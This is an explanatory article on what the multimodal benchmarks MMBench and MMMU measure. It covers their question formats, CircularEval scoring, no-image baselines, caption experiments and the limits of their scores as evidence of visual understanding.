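# What multimodal benchmarks such as MMBench and MMMU measure, and what they leave out of visual understanding

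## How multimodal models are tested with questions about images

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, and sometimes video, as well as text. The chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run on such models, and people use them to describe photographs, read scanned documents and interpret charts. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of image questions with known answers. Two of the best known are MMBench, which covers everyday visual abilities, and MMMU, which takes its questions from college exams. The result is usually a single percentage, which readers commonly take as a measure of how well a model understands pictures.

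Question sets of this kind grew out of simpler recognition tests, in which a program had to name the object in a photograph. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) dates the era of these tests to roughly 2009–2015. One of them, the ImageNet contest, had 1,000 categories. Programs improved until scores no longer separated them, which researchers call saturation, and some high scores depended on superficial cues such as texture. The field then moved on to questions in ordinary language. Papers call the models that answer them vision-language models, large multimodal models or multimodal large language models, and for tests with still pictures the names are interchangeable.

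### From an image to an answer

The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a multimodal model into a vision encoder, a language model and a part that joins the two. The vision encoder typically cuts the image into small squares, or patches, and converts each into a vector (a list of numbers). It then mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of brown fur also reflects the dog around it. The joining part converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for text.

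A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. After the conversion, the image is a sequence of visual tokens, and in many designs these join the question's tokens in a single sequence. The language model then generates an answer as it would for any text. It computes a probability for every possible next token given everything so far, adds one token, and repeats until the answer is complete.

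*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 processes images. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, each 14 pixels wide, producing 4,096 vectors, one per patch. It then averages neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. Fine details such as a thin line or a small digit reach the language model only to the extent that averaging preserves them. By contrast, Qwen3-VL, a Chinese model family, merges only two-by-two blocks of vectors and accepts images of varying size.

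The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, started from a finished language model and a finished vision encoder. The team first trained only the part connecting them, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, and left the other two unchanged. It then trained all three together on about a trillion tokens that mixed images with plain text. Some newer models are trained differently. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 was trained on interleaved text, images and video rather than having vision added to a text-only model.

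The language model in a multimodal system has learned many facts, such as that chickens have two legs and the US flag has 50 stars, and it brings these to every question about a picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the picture contradicts such a fact. The researchers added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a third leg to birds, then asked five leading models of early 2025 to count. All five scored 100% on the unaltered pictures but averaged 17% on the altered ones, where about three quarters of their answers were the usual counts. Adding the subject's name, such as "Adidas", to the altered picture lowered accuracy by a further two to six points, which suggests that text is one source of the errors.

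### The benchmark item and the multiple-choice format

Each entry in a benchmark is called an item. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) defines an item as an image, a question, two to four options and the correct answer, or key. A simple item might pair a picture of some apples with the question "How many apples are there?" and the options 4, 3, 2 and 1.

The first large visual question answering dataset, *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), used free-text answers instead of options. It contained about 760,000 questions, each with ten human answers. A program's answer earned a third of a mark for each person who had given exactly the same answer, up to one full mark. This worked tolerably well because nearly nine in ten human answers were single words, and because the programs of the time picked from a list of the thousand most frequent answers. Exact matching is less reliable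 when a model chooses its own wording. As Liu and colleagues pointed out, it counts "bicycle" as an error if the key is "bike".

Marking answers by string matching can greatly understate a model's accuracy. In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the second version of the VQA dataset. Its answers scored 32% under the official string-matching rules and 88% after people corrected the marking.

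Human markers solve the wording problem, but they must be paid for every new experiment, and a different group may give different marks. A second language model can do the marking instead. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing one version of the judging model with a later one raised the scores of identical answers by 6%. The ranking of the twelve tested models stayed the same, so such a judge can still rank models, but scores from different versions of the judge are hard to compare.

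Marking a multiple-choice question only requires comparing the chosen option with the answer key. This takes little effort, works the same way for every model, and can be repeated later by anyone. Questions most often have four options.

The multiple-choice format has drawbacks, and the clearest recent measurements of them come from video. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, gave Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions of EgoSchema, a video benchmark, with and without the options. The model scored 80.6% with the options, but when it answered without them, two judging models accepted only 22.6% and 30.2% of its answers. Much of that gap came from strict marking, since matching each free answer to the nearest option afterwards gave a score of 73.9%. The remaining gap of about seven points is closer to what the options contributed.

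Scoring programs can misread which letter a model chose. In a run on another video benchmark, with the videos withheld, the official scoring program gave the model 17.3% and a more tolerant one gave it 50.8%, largely because the model had put its letters in parentheses. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that harmless changes to option labels and separators also shift accuracy and often reverse the ranking of models. MMBench reduces the effect of lucky guesses with a rule called CircularEval, which requires a model to pick the right answer in every rotation of the options.

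### Accuracy with and without the image

Accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly. Interpreting it requires the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. This is 25% with four options and 20% with five. If the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of the items' individual chance levels.

A model's score can also be compared with its no-image accuracy, which is its accuracy on the same items when it gets the question and options but no image. Papers also call this blind or text-only accuracy. The image gain is accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it.

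Suppose a model answers 70% of a benchmark's four-option questions correctly with the images and 45% without them, while guessing would get about 25%. The image gain is the difference between the first two scores, or 25 percentage points. Someone who compared 70% only with chance would attribute 45 points to visual ability, but the model can get 20 of those from the text alone. Text shortcuts that make this possible include telltale wording, implausible wrong options, and facts the model learned in training. Data leakage, in which benchmark questions or answers end up in the training data, can have the same effect.

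Two benchmarks can therefore show nearly the same score for different reasons. In tests by Piercy and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% on EgoSchema and 82.6% on Perception Test, both of which ask questions about videos. Without the videos, it still scored 47.6% on EgoSchema, where chance is 20%, but only 37.8% on Perception Test, six points above chance. The Perception Test score is therefore much better evidence of how well the model uses video.

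Subtracting the no-image score does not show how often a model used the picture. The model in the example may have ignored the picture on 450 of its 700 correct answers, or used it on all of them, and the no-image run shows that those 450 items cannot distinguish the two cases. A model with 90% no-image accuracy can gain at most ten percentage points from seeing the images, however good its vision.

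Researchers also have to decide what counts as "no image". In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models with the image absent, replaced by blank white, or replaced by random noise, and averaged the three results into one baseline. They also expressed the gain over the run with no image as a share of accuracy, which in the example would be 25/70, or about 36%. Averaged over nine benchmarks, this share was 73–74% for the smallest of eight openly released models and 68–70% for those with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The drop is small and was measured in three model families. Fu and colleagues suspect that larger language models answer more questions from what they already know. If so, rising scores partly reflect better language models.

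Early tests already showed that programs could answer many questions without the image. In a 2015 paper, Agrawal and colleagues tested programs that received only the question. These scored 48–50% on free-text answers, against 57.75% for the best program with the image. Answering "yes" to everything earned 29.66%. People scored 40.81% without the image and 83.30% with it. On an earlier, smaller dataset, *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reports 17.15% for a question-only program, 19.43% for the best program with images, and 7.86% for people without the images. Programs did better than people without the images because they had learned which answers were common in the dataset.

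Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, showed that questions about images could often be answered correctly without seeing the image. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the picture and tended to ask about things that were in it. The researchers then found, for each question, a second similar image with a different answer. Tested on the new pairs, every program trained on the old data was less accurate, with or without access to the images.

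### What a single question may require

A question about an image can call for several abilities at once. *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a small benchmark of 218 questions, distinguishes six: recognizing objects and scenes, reading text in the image, spatial awareness, knowledge, mathematics and writing a good answer. One item pairs a picture of three children at a blackboard with sums on it with the question of what the girl on the right will write. The model has to tell the girls from the boys, find the one on the right, read her sum and work it out.

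The answer to such an item does not show which steps the model carried out correctly, even when the answer is right. The first three abilities on that list need the picture, but a language model can supply knowledge and do calculations without it, once it has the relevant words and numbers. Scores on a benchmark heavy in facts and calculation can therefore rise year after year as language models improve, with little change in how well they read images. Even a benchmark that tests only visual skills combines them into one percentage, although a model may name every object in a room and still misjudge which of two is nearer.

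### Visual grounding

An answer is visually grounded if it would change when the relevant part of the image changed. Accuracy on ordinary pictures cannot show this, because the usual answer is also the correct one. For example, a model could correctly answer that a rabbit in a picture has two ears either by counting them or by recalling that rabbits have two ears.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair is normal, and the other has been edited to change a number, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. Sixteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When models got an edited picture wrong, they gave the normal number 77% of the time. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on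 the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones, well below the 64.6% of Google's much smaller Gemma-4-31B. In the main runs, the models answered without reasoning at length first. Switching reasoning on for four of them added 3.8 points on average, so the lack of lengthy reasoning explains only a little of the drop.

The experiment also shows that a large gain in accuracy from seeing the image does not prove grounding. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the questions barely changed the results, which means that the models recognised the parrot in the picture and then recalled its usual number of parts. Such a model would lose accuracy without the image, even though it does not count anything.

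A more direct test is to ask the same question about two pictures that differ in the detail that decides the answer. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 687 such pairs. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs with both answers correct. Collapse rate is the share of pairs given the same answer twice, counting only pairs in which the model got at least one picture right. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a pair accuracy of 23.3% and a collapse rate of 50.6%, while GPT-5.5, from 2026, had 78.6% and 5.8%. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate, 2.9%, but a pair accuracy of only 41.6%, because its answers nearly always changed with the picture and were often still wrong.

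## MMBench: twenty everyday visual abilities

In 2023 researchers had few good ways to compare multimodal models across many abilities. The large question sets each covered one kind of task, and a broader test called OwlEval had only 82 questions and needed people to mark the answers. Liu and colleagues released MMBench in August of that year and a revised version, 1.1, with 3,217 multiple-choice questions, in April 2024.

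Liu and colleagues began with a list of 20 abilities and wrote 10 to 20 example questions for each. Undergraduate and graduate student volunteers then expanded the set until every ability had at least 125 questions. They took 80.5% of the images from the Internet and wrote the questions and options for them. The rest came from a dozen existing collections, such as COCO (everyday photographs) and ScienceQA (science questions). Where a collection had a validation portion, which developers are not supposed to train on, the volunteers took images from there. The team published the answers to 40% of the questions and kept the others secret, so developers must send their models' answers to a server to have those scored.

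Twelve of the abilities fall under perception and eight under reasoning. They form six groups, on which GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, had these scores in 2024:

| Group | Abilities | What one question asks | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | Image style, scene, emotion, quality, topic | Whether the image is a photo, a painting or a CT scan | 77.6% |
| Fine-grained perception, one object | Locating and counting objects, attributes, celebrities and landmarks, reading text | How many apples and bananas there are | 73.8% |
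| Fine-grained perception, several objects | Spatial relationships, comparing attributes, actions | Whether the candies in two jars have the same colour | 71.5% |
| Attribute reasoning | Physical properties, function, a person's identity | What a tool is for | 85.3% |
| Relation reasoning | Social, physical and natural relations | Which of two players is closer to the football | 68.6% |
| Logic reasoning | Charts, tables and code; predicting what happens next | Which fruit most children like, according to the image | 63.6% |

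Most of what MMBench tests is recognition, including much of what is classed as reasoning. One question shows an object and asks which of four statements about it is correct. The answer is that it is the hardest naturally occurring substance on Earth, so a model has to recognise a diamond and recall a fact that it learned from text. Another asks for the profession of the people in a picture, with librarian, radio host, gardener and lawyer among the options. A question under physical relations asks the model to count the tennis balls on a racket. GPT-4V did best on attribute reasoning, the group with the diamond question, and worst on logic reasoning, which covers two of the 20 abilities and therefore only about a tenth of the questions.

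### Two filters for bad questions

The volunteers' raw questions had two common defects. Some gave away the answer in the text, and others were wrong. Liu and colleagues used models to find both.

To find questions that could be answered without the image, MMBench gave three language models (GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Qwen-Max) only the text. If most of them answered correctly, a person checked the question and removed it if it was unfit. The main text sets the threshold at more than half of the models, but the appendix sets it at more than two, which would mean all three. Under either threshold, a question that only one model could answer from the text passed this filter. A model's answer also counted as correct only if it was right under every rotation of the options, so a question could pass even if all three models answered correctly in three of four rotations.

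Five multimodal models answered every question, and a person then checked for errors in those that all five got wrong. This check would miss a wrong answer key if any of the models consistently gave the same wrong answer, and the question would stay in the benchmark and count in that model's favour.

### CircularEval step by step

Ordinary scoring asks a model each question once, so lucky guesses count as correct, and a preference for one letter can raise or lower the score depending on where the correct answers are placed. Liu and colleagues counted how often each model chose A, B, C and D, and found that several had such preferences. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that image benchmarks still have option positions that reward guessing.

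CircularEval gives the model a four-option question four times. Each time, the options move up one place and the first goes to the end, so the correct answer appears once under each letter. In the paper's example, a question about counting apples has the options 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the correct answer is 4. The correct letter is A in the first pass, D in the second (3, 2, 1, 4), C in the third (2, 1, 4, 3) and B in the fourth (1, 4, 3, 2). The model answers A, D, B and B, so it gets no credit for the question, even though only its third answer is wrong. Testing can stop at the first error, so the method takes less than four times as much computation as ordinary scoring.

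This rule makes lucky guesses rare on four-option questions, where a random guesser gets credit with probability (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.4%. The probability is 1/27 for three options and 1/4 for two, so questions with fewer options are easier to guess. The rule also lowers the scores of models that are usually right. A model with a 90% chance of answering correctly on each pass, independently of the other passes, gets all four right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time.

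The passes are far from independent. GPT-4V scored 85.1% with ordinary scoring on the public part of the benchmark. If its passes had been independent and every question had four options, it would have scored about 52% under CircularEval. It scored 74.3%, 10.8 points below its ordinary score, so most of its correct answers were stable. Of the questions it failed under CircularEval, it had answered about 42% correctly with ordinary scoring, some by luck and some perhaps from partial knowledge.

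OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, fell from 36.7% with ordinary scoring to 2.6% under CircularEval. Liu and colleagues describe its performance as random and attribute this to a lack of instruction tuning, which is training to follow requests. CircularEval also widened the gaps between better models. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5, another open model, led the 7-billion version by 2.1 points with ordinary scoring and 4.7 points under CircularEval.

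CircularEval becomes stricter as the number of options grows. *MangaUB* (Ikuta, Wöhler and Aizawa, 2024) applied it to questions about Japanese comics, some with seven options. A model that is right 90% of the time on each pass would pass only 48% of the seven-option questions. *MangaUB* therefore added a second score, which counts a question as solved if the model chose the correct answer more often than any other. The effect of option count also makes CircularEval scores hard to compare across benchmarks with different numbers of options. CircularEval changes only the order of the options, while Humanity's First Exam tests whether answers stay the same when the question changes too.

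### The score without images

Liu and colleagues checked the finished benchmark by giving GPT-4-Turbo the questions without the images. It scored 2.9%, which they call random-level. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the questions require the images. GPT-4 was one of the three models used to filter the questions, so many of those it could answer from the text alone had already been removed.

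The 2.9% is also a CircularEval score, so it is not comparable with the 25% chance level of ordinary scoring. A model that answered correctly half the time on each pass, twice the chance level, would get credit for only about 6% of four-option questions if its passes were independent. Subtracting 2.9% from GPT-4V's 74.3% would therefore overstate how much the model gains from seeing the images. The MMStar paper reports its own measurement of MMBench without images.

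### Finding the chosen option in a free answer

Many models of 2024 replied in sentences even when the question offered lettered options. The scoring program searched each reply for a letter and found one in 91.8% of GPT-4V's replies, but in only 64.8% of those from VisualGLM-6B, a small open model. When the search failed, the program sent the question, options and reply to GPT-4, a language model, which returned the letter of the closest option, or Z if none was close. With ordinary scoring, this step raised VisualGLM-6B's score from 39.9% to 63.1%. Without it, the benchmark would have partly measured whether a model follows the answer format.

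On about 420 replies in which the letter search had failed, GPT-4 chose the same option as human volunteers 91.5% of the time. Only about 8% of GPT-4V's replies reached the GPT-4 extractor, so at that rate extraction errors would affect roughly 0.7% of all its replies. When Liu and colleagues used weaker language models as extractors, the scores of the best closed models changed by at most 0.3 points, and VisualGLM-6B's by about 1.4.

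Refusals can also lower a model's score. GPT-4V declined to answer in 1.8% of all passes, and 74% of the questions it refused asked it to recognise a celebrity. In one example, it replied that it could not identify real people in images. If the questions it refused had all counted as correct, its score would have risen from 74.3% to 76.2%. A low score on celebrity recognition can therefore reflect a company's policy as well as a model's ability.

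### A stronger language model behind the same vision encoder

Three of the LLaVA models that Liu and colleagues tested use the same vision encoder, and their developers trained them on the same multimodal data. They differ in the language model. Scores on the part of the benchmark with secret answers rose with its strength:

| Language model | Overall | Coarse perception | Attribute reasoning | Relation reasoning | Logic reasoning |
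|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 63.4% | 70.0% | 77.6% | 56.2% | 33.2% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 66.9% | 73.1% | 75.5% | 65.5% | 35.9% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 72.3% | 78.3% | 78.4% | 69.4% | 46.2% |

The overall score rose by 8.9 points with no change to the vision encoder. The largest gains were in relation and logic reasoning, but coarse perception also improved by more than eight points.

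The stronger models did not necessarily guess from the text, since the first filter had removed many questions that could be answered that way. A stronger language model may make better use of the same visual tokens, follow the question more closely, or give steadier answers across the four passes. A higher MMBench score is therefore not in itself evidence of a better vision encoder.

MMBench scores also depend on the language of the questions. For the Chinese version, GPT-4 translated the questions and options, people checked the translations, and the pictures stayed the same. InstructBLIP-13B, an open model built on an English-centred language model, fell from 39.8% in English to 13.7% in Chinese, while GPT-4V lost only about two points.

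### Weak spots in 2024

Liu and colleagues took the best score any model had reached on each ability, then examined questions from the abilities where that score was lowest. They found three weaknesses. Models were poor at judging brightness, sharpness, contrast and other low-level properties of an image. They had difficulty with tables, diagrams and layouts, even simple ones. They did badly on spatial relations between objects, in two or three dimensions.

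MMBench also compares three closed models with the best model trained only on open data. The closed models were clearly ahead on charts, tables and code, and on tasks that need outside knowledge, such as recognising celebrities or stating an object's physical properties. They had no advantage on the other abilities. Knowledge therefore accounted for part of the difference between the strongest models of 2024.

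The result for spatial relations needs careful interpretation because the questions are narrower than the name suggests. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted them by relation in *MMBench-Live*, and the five most common were north, east, west, northwest and south. Many of the questions show maps. One asks which country lies north of the country circled in blue. A model that recognises the circled country could answer from its knowledge of geography, without comparing positions in the picture.

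### Scores since 2025

By late 2025 the best MMBench scores were around 90%. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives 90.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.8% for the largest Qwen3-VL with extended reasoning, 83.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A Qwen3-VL model with eight billion parameters scored 85.3%, above GPT-5. On MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions, GPT-5 led the largest Qwen3-VL by 78.4% to 69.3%, so a model's rank on MMBench is a poor guide to its rank on harder questions.

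*MMVistaReason* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models in October 2026, and their MMBench scores ranged only from 85.2% to 92.2%. The paper's own model, with nine billion parameters, came first, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 91.5% and GPT-5.1 at 89.6%. Qwen3.5 with four billion parameters scored 90.2%, and even its base version, before instruction tuning, reached 89.8%. On MMMU, the same eleven models ranged from 57.6% to 77.6%, a spread almost three times as wide.

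MMBench no longer separates leading models. When a model with four billion parameters scores 90%, no larger model can beat it by more than ten points, and any remaining wrong answer keys narrow that margin further. Many other image benchmarks have a similar problem. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found that twelve current models averaged above 90% accuracy on 49.7% of the questions in 18 other benchmarks.

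MMBench is still used. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a leaderboard that averages it with seven other benchmarks. Strong models now score similarly on MMBench, so differences in their ranks come mostly from the other seven.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues built MMBench-Live to update the benchmark with recent images. Their software collects the images, and AI models write and check new questions for the same 20 abilities. One update produced about 5,900 questions for around $30 in one to two hours. Human checkers found 96% of sampled answers correct, so a perfect model would score only about 96%, which leaves little room to rank models that already score above 90%. The researchers tested only six small open models, so their results don't show whether the new questions distinguish between leading models. The most frequent spatial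 relations in the new questions are again compass directions.

They also looked for signs that a model had memorised the old questions by measuring how far its confidence dropped when they reworded the questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model they tested, the drop averaged 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MMBench and 0.006 for the new questions. Both drops are very small, so they give little reason to think that memorised wording explains the high scores, at least for this model. The method mainly detects memorised text, though, and could miss data leakage through the images.

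### What a high score supports

A score above 90% is good evidence that a model can recognise everyday objects, scenes, actions and printed words in a single picture and connect them with common knowledge. With CircularEval, it also shows that the answers rarely depend on the order of the options. It is much weaker evidence about any one ability, because each of the 20 accounts for about 5% of the questions, and a model could fail every question on one of them and still score about 95%. The separate ability scores are therefore more informative than the total.

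Every MMBench question comes with exactly one still picture, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can compare two pictures or follow a video, or what it does when the picture is missing. The twenty abilities also do not include estimating distances in metres, imagining a scene from another viewpoint or following one line through a tangle of others. The correct answer is always among the options, so a model never has to describe what it sees in its own words.

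## MMMU: college exam questions with images

Most MMBench questions are about things that any adult would recognise, while MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) takes its questions from college courses. One requires naming the interval between two notes shown on a musical stave, and another requires calculating the return on a stock index from a table of share prices. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, November 2023) contains 11,550 such questions.

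MMMU is meant to track progress towards Expert AGI, a proposed level at which an AI system does at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a broad range of tasks. College exams seemed a natural starting point because they test adults who specialise in a subject.

### How students collected the questions

Yue and colleagues went through the common university majors and kept those in which images regularly carry useful information, which left 30 subjects in six disciplines. They excluded law and linguistics because it was hard to find enough questions with images. More than 50 university students who specialised in the chosen subjects then gathered questions from textbooks, lecture materials and websites, and wrote some themselves. They were told to prefer questions whose answers appeared separately, such as at the back of the book, because such questions are less likely to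 appear together with their answers in a model's training data.

The students collected about 13,000 questions. The researchers removed duplicates, corrected typing errors and sorted the rest into very easy, easy, medium and hard. They dropped the very easy ones, about 10% of the total. Of the remaining questions, 28% are easy, 45% medium and 27% hard.

About 94% of the questions are multiple-choice, and the other 689 ask for a short answer such as a number. There are 30 types of image, including charts, maps, medical scans, paintings, sheet music and chemical structures. About 7% of the questions come with more than one image. The benchmark has three parts: 150 questions that can serve as worked examples for a model, 900 validation questions that developers can use to adjust their settings, and 10,500 test questions. The validation part has 30 questions from every subject, but the test part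 leans towards science and engineering, which supply half of it. The table gives the number of test questions in each discipline and the accuracy of GPT-4V and BLIP-2, the best open model when the paper first appeared:

| Discipline | Subjects | Test questions | GPT-4V | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and design | Art, art theory, design, music | 1,163 | 65.3% | 49.2% |
| Business | Accounting, economics, finance, management, marketing | 1,428 | 64.3% | 28.6% |
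| Science | Biology, chemistry, geography, mathematics, physics | 2,426 | 48.4% | 27.3% |
| Health and medicine | Basic and clinical medicine, diagnostics, pharmacy, public health | 1,752 | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| Humanities and social science | History, literature, psychology, sociology | 947 | 76.3% | 51.5% |
| Technology and engineering | Agriculture, architecture, computer science, electronics, energy, materials, mechanical engineering | 2,784 | 41.7% | 30.4% |

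MMMU samples college subjects broadly, but it doesn't represent what people mostly use their sight for, which is to find their way around, pick things up, recognise faces, judge how far away a car is and notice that something has moved. Exams rarely test these abilities, because every student has them. An exam question with an image usually tests whether the student knows what the image means, and the image is often a clear drawing made for a textbook.

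Dropping the very easy questions may have pushed the benchmark further in the same direction. The researchers judged difficulty by how hard a question seemed to them, and a question that only requires a careful look would seem very easy to a person, even though it might be hard for a model.

### Seeing, knowing and reasoning in a single question

Yue and colleagues designed MMMU to measure perception, knowledge and reasoning, and most questions mix them. The stock index question, for example, shows a table with the prices and share counts of three stocks at three dates and asks for the return on a price-weighted index between the first date and the second. Answering it requires reading six of the table's 18 numbers, which are prices of 90, 50 and 100 at the first date and 95, 45 and 110 at the second. It also requires knowing that such an index averages the prices and ignores the number of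 shares, and recognizing that a later stock split mentioned in the question doesn't affect this period. The average rises from 80 to 83.33, a return of 4.17%.

GPT-4V answered this question correctly. The only visual skill the question required was reading a small table, which someone could type out for a language model without losing any information.

The question about the musical interval depends much more on sight. The two notes are G and the E flat above it. G to E spans six letters, so the interval is a sixth, and the eight semitones between the notes make it a minor sixth. GPT-4V read the notes as F and D, which are nine semitones apart, and answered "major 6th", which would have been correct for those notes. Neighbouring notes on a stave differ in height by only half the gap between two lines, so a small misreading was enough to make the answer wrong.

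A third question shows a painting and asks where it originally hung, so the image is needed for little more than identifying the work. GPT-4V recognised Velázquez's *Las Meninas* but placed it in the Prado, where it hangs today, instead of King Philip IV's study. All four options mention either Madrid or Philip IV, so a language model that knew some art history could narrow down the painting without seeing it.

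### The human baseline

MMMU's human scores come from 90 college seniors, three for each subject, who each answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject. They could consult their textbooks but not the Internet. Yue and colleagues report scores of 76.2% for the "worst" experts, 82.6% for the "medium" ones and 88.6% for the "best".

No student took the whole test, so these figures appear to combine students from all 30 subjects, each answering in their own field, whereas a model has to answer in all of them. A senior in accounting would presumably do much worse on pharmacy, so 88.6% is far above what any one person would be likely to score. In another respect the standard is low, because an "expert" here is a final-year student with a textbook, not a practising engineer or doctor. The sample is also small. Each student answered 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three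 percentage points of that student's score.

### First results

The scoring is simpler than MMBench's. A model gets each question once, and a program searches its reply for a letter, a number or a concluding phrase. If the program finds no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random. Random guessing scores 23.9% on the test questions.

GPT-4V scored 55.7% in 2023. The best open models then, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, scored about 34%, only ten points above chance. MMMU gives full credit for lucky guesses because it has nothing like CircularEval. If GPT-4V knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, its score would mean it knew about 42% of the answers.

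GPT-4V's lead over the best open models shrank as the questions got harder. It answered 76.1% of the easy questions correctly, against about 41% for the open models, but only 31.2% of the hard ones, where open models reached up to 29.4%. All the models did very badly on geometric shapes, sheet music and chemical structures, and some scores were close to what guessing would give. GPT-4V scored 80.5% on design but 38.6% on music, where guessing would give 31.7%. Yue and colleagues point out that photographs and paintings are more common in training data. Scores had risen a good deal by the following year, when GPT-4o reached 69.1% on the validation questions.

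### Why GPT-4V got questions wrong

Yue and colleagues had experts examine 150 of GPT-4V's wrong answers, chosen at random, and identify the root cause of each. The experts attributed 35% to errors in perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. Another 6% were misunderstandings of the text, 3% were refusals to answer, and about 2% came from mistakes in the benchmark.

With only 150 cases, each of the three large shares could be off by seven or eight points either way, so the order of the causes is uncertain. The boundary between the causes also depends partly on how they are defined. The experts counted an error as perceptual only if the model failed at basic seeing, such as following a sequence from left to right. If the model saw the shapes but didn't know what they stood for, the experts counted the error as missing knowledge. In one computer science question, GPT-4V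 noticed the double circles in a diagram but didn't know that they mark an accept state, in which the machine accepts its input. A stricter definition of visual understanding might include that knowledge.

Some cases are doubtful. One published example is about which aspect of contemporary culture a painting maps. GPT-4V chose information systems on the Internet. Yue and colleagues print that option as the correct answer, yet they class the reply as a perceptual error and explain why the painting is about consumerism and national identities.

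In the analysis, 55% of GPT-4V's errors were in knowledge or reasoning. If it had avoided only those errors, it would have scored about 80% with no improvement in vision. This gives a rough idea of how far a better language model alone could raise the score.

### What happened when captions replaced the images

If a written description of the image works as well as the image, a benchmark mainly tests reading and reasoning about text. Yue and colleagues tested for this with two language models that cannot see images, FLAN-T5-XXL and Vicuna-13B. They gave each model the questions alone, then the questions with any writing that a text-recognition program had found in the image, and then the questions with a caption written by LLaVA-1.5. BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 are multimodal models built on the same two language models, so their scores show roughly what the images themselves added:

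| Language model | Question only | With extracted text | With caption | Multimodal model built on it, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 31.2% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 34.0% (BLIP-2) |
| Vicuna-13B | 31.0% | 31.9% | 32.7% | 33.6% (LLaVA-1.5) |

Neither the extracted text nor the captions helped much. Yue and colleagues concluded that MMMU requires a model to interpret images and text together.

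The last column makes that conclusion doubtful. The real images added only about 2.8 points for one language model and 2.6 for the other, hardly more than the captions did. Models this weak could make little use of visual information in any form, so their scores could not show whether a good description would have been enough. For example, a model that can't calculate a price-weighted index won't do better with a perfect copy of the table.

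The descriptions were probably poor as well. LLaVA-1.5 scored only ten points above chance even with the images, and its captions probably didn't name the notes on a stave correctly. Extracted text can lose its layout, and eighteen numbers from a table are of little use without their rows and columns. GPT-4, the strongest language model in the comparison, scored 33.8% on the questions alone, but Yue and colleagues report no run in which it also had captions.

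*Seeing Is Not Reasoning* repeated the comparison in May 2026 with better models for both captioning and answering. InternVL3, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrote a short caption for each image, and eight openly released multimodal models answered the questions using either the image or the caption. On MMMU they averaged 46.5% with the image and about 49% with the caption, calculated from the paper's ratios.

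That advantage for captions came from three of the models, all in the InternVL3.5 family. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 48.6% with the images and about 58% with the captions. The other five models did slightly better with the images, losing only 1% to 8% of their accuracy when given captions instead. The largest Qwen3-VL in the test, for example, fell from 58.0% to about 55%.

A caption can hardly contain everything in an X-ray or a circuit diagram. Captions did so well partly because the eight models averaged 42.7% with neither image nor caption, which left little for either to add. The result still undercuts the 2023 argument that captions failed because the questions require interpreting image and text together. If that were the reason, better captions should have failed too. The experiment did not include the leading closed models, which may get more out of the images.

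### Scores in 2026

Two Chinese laboratories compared current models on MMMU in February 2026. Alibaba Cloud published its scores in *Qwen3.5*, the launch announcement for the model of that name. The other scores come from ByteDance Seed, the AI laboratory of TikTok's parent company.

| Model | Developer | Alibaba's figure | ByteDance's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 87.2% | 87% |
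| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | ByteDance | – | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 85.0% | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 84.3% | – |
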